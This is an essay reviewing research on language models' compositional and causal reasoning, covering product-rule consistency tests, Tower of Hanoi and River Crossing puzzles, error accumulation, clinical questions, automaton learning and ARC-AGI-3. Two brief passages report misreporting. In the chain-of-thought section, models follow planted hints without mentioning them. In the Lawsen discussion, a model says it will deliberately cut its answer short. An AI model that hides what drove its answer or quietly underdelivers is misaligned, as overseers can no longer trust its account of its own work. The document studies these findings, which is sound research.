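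The cutpoint matters because effects along separate routes add up. Maasch and colleagues illustrate this with the ATE, which follows the same product rule in linear systems. In their example, each arrow multiplies a change by 1.5. Two routes of two arrows lead from X to the cutpoint, and two more lead from there to Y. Each half has an effect of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, so the total is 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. Adding a three-arrow route that bypasses the cutpoint raises the total by 1.5³ = 3.375 to 23.625, which the product no longer matches.

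Monotonicity has to hold for every link, although the theorem as worded requires it only between X and Y. The proof uses it at each link, and the result can fail without it. Suppose Celine is happy exactly when Xinyu isn't, and Daphne is happy exactly when Celine isn't. Daphne's mood then always matches Xinyu's, so the PNS from Xinyu to Daphne is 1, even though both links have a PNS of 0.

### Valid answers and consistent answers

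The test compares the product of a model's answers about the links with two other numbers. If the product matches the true value, the composition is valid. If it matches the model's direct answer about the whole chain, the composition is consistent. For a chain whose true PNS is 0.36, the four possible classes look like this:

| Class | Answers for the links | Product | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
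| Valid, consistent | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Valid, inconsistent | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Invalid, consistent | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Invalid, inconsistent | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The model in the second row gets every link right, but its direct answer for the whole chain contradicts those links. That answer, 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9), is Celine's effect on Yasmin. The model may have overlooked that Celine can be happy without Xinyu.

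Maasch and colleagues accept a relative error of up to 0.1, so any value between 0.324 and 0.396 counts as correct for this chain. An answer of 0.45 fails because it is 25% too high. They call a model's reasoning about a quantity valid only if at least 90% of its estimates fall within the threshold, and near-valid if at least 75% do, because its answers vary. The threshold is harder to meet for products than for single links. A model that overestimates each of the three links by 5% passes on every link, but its product is about 16% too high.

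### The party experiment

The full problem has eight guests, and Celine and Daphne are the cutpoints, so Xinyu can affect Yasmin's mood only through both of them. This gives three products to check. The first multiplies Xinyu's effect on Celine by Celine's effect on Yasmin, the second does the same with Daphne in place of Celine, and the third multiplies the effects along all three links.

The researchers gave each model the rules and the number of candies each guest received, then asked whether a certain guest was happy. In a second prompt, they asked the same question but told the model to suppose that another guest was happy, or unhappy, regardless of the candies. They used Llama 3 to convert the replies to yes or no and calculated the PNS from them, obtaining 1,000 estimates of each quantity per model. Because the models never had to state or multiply a probability, the experiment tests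 whether their yes/no answers about near and distant effects are consistent with each other, not whether they know the product rule.

They tested seven models and gave four of them a second version of the prompt, with two worked examples to elicit a chain of thought.

| Model | Basic prompt | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Llama 3, Phi-3-Mini | Invalid, inconsistent | Not tested |
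| Llama 3.1, Llama 3.1 Math | Invalid, inconsistent | Invalid, inconsistent |
| GPT-4o | Invalid, inconsistent | Nearly valid, inconsistent |
| o1 | Valid, consistent | Valid, consistent |

Only o1's answers implied the same effect of Xinyu on Yasmin by every route. The other six models produced no valid direct estimates of that effect with either prompt.

With the basic prompt, no more than 3% of GPT-4o's estimates were valid for any quantity. With a chain of thought, the average share of valid estimates rose above 77% for the five shorter effects and above 95% for the three products, but stayed at zero for the direct estimate. Some of its errors must have cancelled out, because the products were valid more often than the effects that went into them. Across all quantities, 75.1% of its estimates met the threshold, so it only just qualified as near-valid.

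In the replies the researchers read, GPT-4o sometimes left out one of the guests who affected another, drew a conclusion that didn't follow from its previous step, or followed only part of the chain of effects. Some of the Llama models' mistakes came from poor handling of numbers. The basic prompts asked for replies as concise as possible, which discourages written steps. A lack of computation may therefore explain part of the failure with those prompts, although o1 reasons before it answers regardless of the prompt.

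### Errors on longer paths

Maasch and colleagues report in their abstract that errors increased with the complexity of causal paths for all models except o1. In the detailed results, GPT-4o was also a partial exception when it used a chain of thought. Its errors did not rise steadily, but they were still more than ten times larger with six guests between cause and effect than with three.

Part of any such increase comes from the way the researchers measured errors. Each link multiplies the PNS by a number no greater than 1, so the true value tends to shrink as the path gets longer, and the same absolute error becomes a larger relative one. For example, an error of 0.04 passes when the true value is 0.8 (5%) but fails when it is 0.36 (11%). Small random errors would produce the same trend. But they would not explain why all 1,000 of GPT-4o's direct estimates missed the threshold, and the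 replies that stopped partway suggest that longer paths do cause real difficulty. Reporting absolute errors as well would help separate the two effects.

### What consistency adds to accuracy

Internal consistency is more direct evidence about a world model than accuracy is, because a model can get several answers right by a different method each time. If all of a model's answers came from one causal graph that satisfied the theorem's assumptions, they would obey the product rule even if the graph were wrong. The automaton-based tests of Vafa and colleagues use the same principle.

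Consistency is easy without a world model, though. A model that ignored every supposition would give the same answer whether Xinyu was happy or not. Its PNS would be 0 for every pair of guests, and 0 × 0 × 0 = 0. A useful test must therefore also require accuracy.

Inconsistent answers also do not prove that an LLM lacks a causal model. The LLM may work out the graph correctly from the text and then make a mistake partway along a long path, and GPT-4o's incomplete replies are compatible with that. The story also states all the rules, so the LLM does not need any stored knowledge of the party. At most, the experiment shows whether an LLM can build a causal model from a prompt and use it consistently across questions.

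### The limits of one story

All of these results come from a single word problem in which every rule is an "or". If Xinyu is happy, the effect spreads to all the other guests, so the right answer is yes whenever a question supposes that Xinyu is happy. If Xinyu is unhappy, Yasmin is happy whenever any of the seven others gets enough candies. A model can check this by scanning the numbers, without working out who affects whom. The story also appears to name the guests in causal order, which would make the same method work for the shorter effects.

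This shortcut weakens the evidence from o1's success, because o1 may have scanned the list instead of following the causal paths. It also makes the other models' failures more striking, since they missed an easy way to the right answer. Maasch and colleagues say the experiment demonstrates their method and is not a benchmark, and that success on such tasks is necessary but not sufficient to show that language models can reason. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores may be a poor guide to how models in use in 2026 perform.

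### Learning the links from examples

The party problem gives the rules in the prompt. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) tests what models learn when they have to infer the rules from examples. The researchers invented worlds with a known causal graph and simple true/false rules, and turned observations of these worlds into text. They trained language models further on this text, then tested them on simple predictions and on questions about association and intervention. Because the worlds were invented, the models could not recall answers from their original training.

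The models learned the individual causal rules. They could also cope with a change in how often different situations occurred if their training included some examples of the new situations. But they struggled to join rules into new chains, handle scenarios with a new structure, and transfer what they had learned to related tasks. The study concludes that language models learn local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole.

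Models' difficulty with new chains of causal rules is the strongest support for that conclusion, because anyone who knows each rule has all the information needed to join them. Failure on questions about interventions would be weaker evidence, because the Causal Hierarchy Theorem implies that even an ideal learner might need more than observations to answer them.

The result resembles what Balesni and colleagues found for invented families, where models recalled each fact but could not combine two of them without writing out the link between them. This suggests testing whether models trained on an invented world succeed when they can write down each intermediate state. If they still failed, the case that they lack a usable causal model would be much stronger.

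### Coloured grids with known causes

In *CausalARC*, Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli use puzzles modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. They write each rule as a causal model in code, so they can change part of an input grid, hold everything else fixed and calculate what the output would have been.

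*Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models* (January 2026) reports results for newer models. The models had to predict a counterfactual output, write a program for the rule, or identify the logical functions connecting input and output. Accuracy varied widely, and no model was best at everything. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost perfect on the logical tasks, possibly because they had trained on similar material. Grok 4 was better at predicting outputs than at writing programs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini showed the opposite pattern.

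The uneven results are only weak evidence that models lack a single representation of a puzzle's rule. A solver that had worked out the rule should be able both to apply it and to write it down, but the two settings used partly different puzzles, and writing a correct program is a separate skill. The samples were also small, with six puzzles and ten prompts for each in the counterfactual setting and only three puzzles in the logical setting.

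CausalARC also tested whether counterfactual examples in the prompt helped. On the counterfactual tasks, 11 of 17 models did at least as well with the examples as without them. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because it counts ties as successes, and even useless examples would often produce a tie. CausalARC is useful here mainly because it gives newer models causal problems that they cannot solve from general knowledge. It does not yet show whether their answers about separate effects are consistent with each other.

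### Changing one link

A fairer version of the party test would use many random causal graphs, which the open-source task generator from Maasch and colleagues can produce. The stories should list the guests in random order and include some who are happy only when another guest isn't, so that models can't succeed by scanning for large numbers. The product rule would fail for some of these graphs, but researchers could still calculate the correct effects from the rules in each story.

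Other equations could extend the test beyond chains. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) describes a dataset of thousands of causal questions in symbols, code and ordinary language. The questions cover total effects, direct effects and indirect effects, which pass through an intermediate variable. In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, so asking a model for all three in the same system would be another way to check whether its answers are consistent.

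The most informative change would be to alter one rule and ask all the questions again. In the four-guest example, suppose that Daphne now needs fewer candies, and so gets enough 75% of the time instead of 50%. The PNS of the link from Celine to Daphne falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and every effect that passes through it should halve:

| Effect | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Xinyu on Celine | 0.80 | 0.80 |
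| Daphne on Yasmin | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Celine on Daphne | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Xinyu on Daphne | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Celine on Yasmin | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Xinyu on Yasmin | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Constant answers would fail this test, and so would separate rules of thumb for near and distant effects.

Researchers could also try this test on a model that has learned an invented world from examples. They would train it further on Daphne's new rule alone, using no text that mentioned the other guests, and then ask about Xinyu's effect on Yasmin. If the network answered from a single causal model, its answer about Xinyu's effect should change without further training. It would probably give its old answer if it had stored that effect separately.

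## Does longer reasoning remove the failures?

If models fail because one forward pass allows too few steps, the failures should disappear once a model can write as many steps as a problem needs. As this view predicts, reasoning models score higher on causal benchmarks and on long comparisons of dates, but most of those problems are fairly short. In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty and reported that their accuracy eventually fell to zero.

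### Four puzzles of adjustable difficulty

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose rules stay the same as their size N grows.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
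| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order | Roughly proportional to N |

The prompt stated all the rules, and a program checked every move. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer and sampled 25 answers at each size.

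The results differed across three ranges of difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both scored zero. The same pattern appeared when the ordinary models could make repeated attempts until they had used as many tokens as the reasoning models.

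The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models began to fail completely. The chains then got shorter, although most were far below the token limit. This shortening was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Allowing the models more computation is therefore not enough to remove the failures. These runs can't show whether using it would help, because the models stopped early.

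Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy barely changed, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The researchers find this surprising, since following a procedure should take much less work than finding one.

The two algorithms make the result less surprising. The one for Tower of Hanoi is the standard recursive method, which the models had probably learned already. The one for Checker Jumping tries each possible move in turn and backtracks when it gets stuck, so a model that followed it would still have to search for the solution. Neither prompt reduced the number of moves the model had to write without a mistake.

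### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known criticism is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply written mostly by Claude Opus. It points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore carry at most five pairs across, but the Apple researchers tested six or more.

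They removed those puzzles in a November 2025 revision. The main result for River Crossing still holds, because the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. Six people and a boat can be arranged across two banks in at most 2⁷ = 128 ways, so even an exhaustive search would be short.

Lawsen also argues that the models hit their token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit. The revised study stops at 12 disks. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the failures came well before the limit and suggests that the models deliberately cut their answers short, citing a transcript in which a model wrote that it would do so. That could explain unfinished lists but not wrong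 moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. That is fair, but if a model can write out the general rule and still misapplies it somewhere in a list of 255 moves, its problem is executing the rule rather than lacking it.

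### A collapse made of small errors

Accuracy can collapse suddenly at some puzzle size even if nothing changes inside the model at that size. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine disks. If errors are independent, as in the decay argument of Dziri and colleagues, the eight-disk score implies an accuracy of 99.3% per move. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the same accuracy per move would give success rates of 43% with seven disks and 3% with nine.

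The assumption of independence is too simple, however. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that it fits the accuracy of real models poorly. They propose that a model attends slightly too much or too little to each token, and that these small errors add up over a long task because they tend to point the same way. A wrong token comes out when the total error crosses a threshold τ. If there are q plausible directions in which to go wrong, the accuracy on a task of length c is

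P(E₁² + … + E_q² < τ²),

where each E is a random error with mean 0 and variance σ²c². With two directions this simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where r = 2σ²/τ² measures the noise. The table uses r = 0.0001 and, for comparison, independent errors at a rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length of task | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
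| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

As errors accumulate, accuracy stays almost perfect at first and then drops quickly. This looks like a collapse of reasoning, even though the noise level stays the same.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. The fit is good evidence that errors build up gradually, but weaker evidence for the attention explanation, because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and prompt, and a version with a different growth rate fitted about as well.

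If small errors are the problem, correcting them along the way should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle one move at a time. For each move, the system gives a model only the current position of the disks, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. The system repeats the request until one answer is a set number of votes ahead of every other, then goes on to the next move. It solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes just over a million moves, without an error.

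Voting is so effective because the chance of an error falls rapidly as k grows. Suppose each reply is right 99% of the time, replies are independent, and all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. A wrong answer then wins a vote with probability 1/(1 + 99ᵏ). The chance of getting all million moves right is about 34% with k = 3 and about 99% with k = 4.

The software breaks the task into steps and passes the current position to the model, so the model never has to track a long history. The success shows that unreliable execution can be corrected from outside the model. A reasoning model working alone has to notice its own mistakes, and in the Apple study Claude often stuck to an early wrong solution on hard puzzles.

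Apple's River Crossing results don't fit the account of accumulating errors. At 99.3% accuracy per move, a model should complete an 11-move puzzle about 93% of the time, yet the models often made an illegal move by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models saw few examples in training. That supports the pattern-matching view, although River Crossing also requires more planning per move than Tower of Hanoi.

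The other is the drop in effort. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay of July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames Apple's results on a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He claims models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He may well be right, since how long a model reasons depends on how its developers trained it. But he gives no figures, and he says it would be interesting to revisit the results.

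### Questions about medical records

Most uses of language models have little in common with puzzles. Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, looked for the same decline in 301 questions that clinicians had written about patients' records. A one-step question asks for a single fact, such as the patient's allergies. A four-step question might ask for a summary of all specialist consultations and any recommendations that nobody had followed up.

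| Steps | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 30.6% | 34.2% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 46 | 28.3% | 30.4% | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 42 | 21.4% | 19.0% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| 4 | 102 | 17.6% | 19.6% | 14.7% | 23.5% |

Accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, and switching on Claude's reasoning did not make the decline significantly less steep. Basu concludes that extra computation doesn't fix the models' weakness in multi-step reasoning.

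The experiment hardly tested extra computation, though. Claude could use up to 3,000 tokens to reason, but it averaged only 70 on one-step questions and 136 on four-step questions. When Basu raised the limit to 16,000, the averages rose only to between 83 and 190. o4-mini, a reasoning model set to high effort, also showed a significant decline, which is better evidence.

It is also doubtful that combining facts was the main difficulty. The models got about two thirds of the one-step questions wrong, even though these require no combining. Basu had cut each record to 8,000 characters, and in more than half of the one-step cases Claude declined to answer or left out what the clinician wanted. The cuts can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still declined when the excerpts were four times as long. But some of that decline may arise because a summary of many consultations gives a model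 more ways to differ from the clinician's answer than an allergy list does. Basu did not ask the parts of each question separately, so we can't tell whether the models failed to combine the facts or failed to find them.

### Working out the rules of a hidden machine

In the puzzles, the prompt gives the rules. A harder test is to have the model discover the rules by experiment, because it must choose what to try and combine the results. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this task with finite automata, the same kind of world that Vafa and colleagues used for taxi routes and Othello.

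The hidden automaton accepts some strings of letters and rejects others. The model can submit a string to find out whether the automaton accepts it, or propose a complete automaton to find out whether it is correct. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) describes the usual form of this game, in which a wrong proposal is answered with a counterexample, a string that one automaton accepts and the other rejects.

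Computer scientists have long had reliable methods for this game, and *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* uses two of them, L* and TTT, for comparison. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) illustrates L* with an automaton that accepts strings containing an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The learner keeps a table of what happens when it adds various endings to the strings it has tried:

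| String so far | Nothing added | a added | b added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| a | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| b | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| ab | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Only the added letters distinguish the last three rows from one another, so the automaton needs at least four states. Four are enough, because the automaton only has to track whether the number of a's is odd and whether the number of b's is odd.

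Menaged and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply as the automata grew. Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones, so longer reasoning helps with discovery. But reasoning models were still far less reliable and efficient than the classic algorithms. The agents chose uninformative questions, failed to combine their evidence, and proposed badly constructed automata.

These failures are of at least two kinds. A model can lose track of an earlier reply, which is a memory problem that a table of replies would solve. It can also fail to combine the information it has, proposing an automaton that contradicts the replies even when all of them are in its context. Giving the agents an automatically updated table would show how much of the shortfall comes from each.

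### ARC-AGI-3 between March and September 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. People without special training can solve all the games, but leading language models scored below 1% in early tests.

The foundation then studied 160 runs by two of these models, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often noticed what an action did without working out how the game as a whole worked. In one game, Opus had found by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. This was a clear compositional failure, because Opus knew what both actions did but never worked out that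 it had to line up the container before pouring to reproduce the target picture.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about combining keys for Breakout, an arcade game with a paddle and bricks, and wasted its moves playing it that way. The pattern-matching view predicts this kind of error.

Opus even won a level with the wrong theory. It treated clicking as a way to teleport its character, when the game was about matching and pushing shapes. The first level was simple enough for clicking to work. After winning it, Opus treated the theory as confirmed, applied it to the second level and got stuck.

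These runs are no longer strong evidence against language models, because scores have since risen. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name scored 30.16%. In September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

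The rise refutes the claim that systems built on language models cannot discover how an unfamiliar game works and act on it. It also shows that inferring a permanent limit from a low score is risky. Only a few months earlier, The Decoder had written that the analysis of the 160 runs would probably encourage critics who see language models as pattern matchers.

The scores don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because Opus 5 and Astra differ from the earlier models in their training as well as in how much they reason. The comparison between Astra's two harnesses is more informative because the model is the same in both. Context management determines what the model can still read of a long game, so the 37-point gain suggests that much of the remaining failure came from losing track of information. However, the OpenAI features may also have given the model extra computation, or Astra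 may have practiced with them in training.

How Astra succeeds is an open question. It may build an accurate model of each game, or training on many similar games may have given it a large stock of mechanisms to try. Opus won a level by accident, so a win alone can't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to read Astra's runs as closely as they read the earlier ones and test what it predicts about moves it has not made.

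### Whether the written steps produce the answer

The discussion so far assumes that a model reaches its answer through the reasoning written in its chain of thought. Summarizing the research for Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that writing a chain improves accuracy, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens in the network and much of it can be removed without harm.

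Several experiments support her. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University trained models on incorrect or irrelevant reasoning traces for a formal task, and they performed no worse than models trained on correct ones. A model trained only on correct traces sometimes produced an invalid trace and still reached the right solution. A 2024 paper from New York University found that rows of dots could replace a written chain of reasoning. Another study estimated that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open reasoning models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

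Kambhampati thinks models do something between retrieval and reasoning, but closer to retrieval. He compares the tokens they write to mumbling to jog one's memory. In his view, the tokens make a correct continuation more likely, and their meaning hardly matters.

That can't be true of every task, because accuracy in He and colleagues' rotation task fell to chance when filler replaced the written orientations. The results with dots are compatible with this if the work in those tasks could be done in parallel.

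The finding that many steps have little effect is ambiguous too. Someone who multiplies 37 by 49, gets 1,813 and then checks the answer by another method could delete the check without changing the result, or could perhaps delete the original working and rely on the check. Each part seems unnecessary when removed alone, but at least one of them is needed.

A chain can also contribute to an answer without accurately explaining how the model reached it. The newsletter article *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints pointing to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. The models followed the hints but frequently didn't mention them. On ordinary questions, outright inconsistency seems much rarer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in 2.17% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04% for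 Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. Flash, for example, switched arguments between two equivalent questions about whether one place lies south of another. A low rate on this measure doesn't rule out hidden influences like the hints, since an influence that sways a model the same way every time produces no inconsistency.

Models may also be copying the form of reasoning they saw in training. Another Arizona State study, by Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues, trained small models on artificial tasks and found that accuracy fell when the required chain was slightly longer than those in training, or when a meaningless token changed the format. Sean Goedecke objects that such toy models are a poor guide to large ones, partly because reasoning probably depends on language. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* also mentions a chain that contradicted itself over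 whether the United States was founded in a leap year, though its reporter found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the question easily. The toy experiments show that training can produce this kind of imitation, but not how much of it remains in a model trained on far more varied problems.

The evidence on the best models is limited because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in geometry in May 2026, the company released a summary of the model's reasoning that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can check the proof without the raw chain, but they can't tell from the summary which written steps the model needed.

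### Experiments that would settle it

A useful experiment would compare puzzles that differ in familiarity but have solutions of about the same length. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves. If disks may move only between neighbouring pegs, moving five disks from one end peg to the other takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 moves. A model whose only problem is accumulating errors should do about equally well on both once it has the rule for each. If a model did far worse on the less common version, that would support the pattern-matching view.

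Researchers could also remove the earlier text and restart a failed solution from the position just before the first wrong move. If the model then continued correctly, the long history probably caused the original error. If it repeated the mistake, it would lack a correct rule for that position, however long it could reason.

To test the effect of computation directly, researchers could have the same model solve the same problems with reasoning chains of several fixed lengths, since a model that chooses its own length may stop early. Replacing the chain with filler of equal length would show whether its content matters. Researchers could also alter one intermediate result, for example by moving a disk to another peg in the model's written record, and check whether the later moves fit the altered position. If they did, the model would be using what it wrote, whereas moves that still followed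 from the original position would have another source, perhaps a memorised solution.

Tests that use games with hidden rules should question the model as well as score its play. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* that a learned world model should support many uses, including predicting states the agent hasn't seen and detecting when the rules have changed. After a model wins a level, an examiner could ask what an untried action would do, then change one rule without warning. Opus would have failed this test after its accidental win, because its theory about clicking would have given wrong predictions for any level that required pushing.
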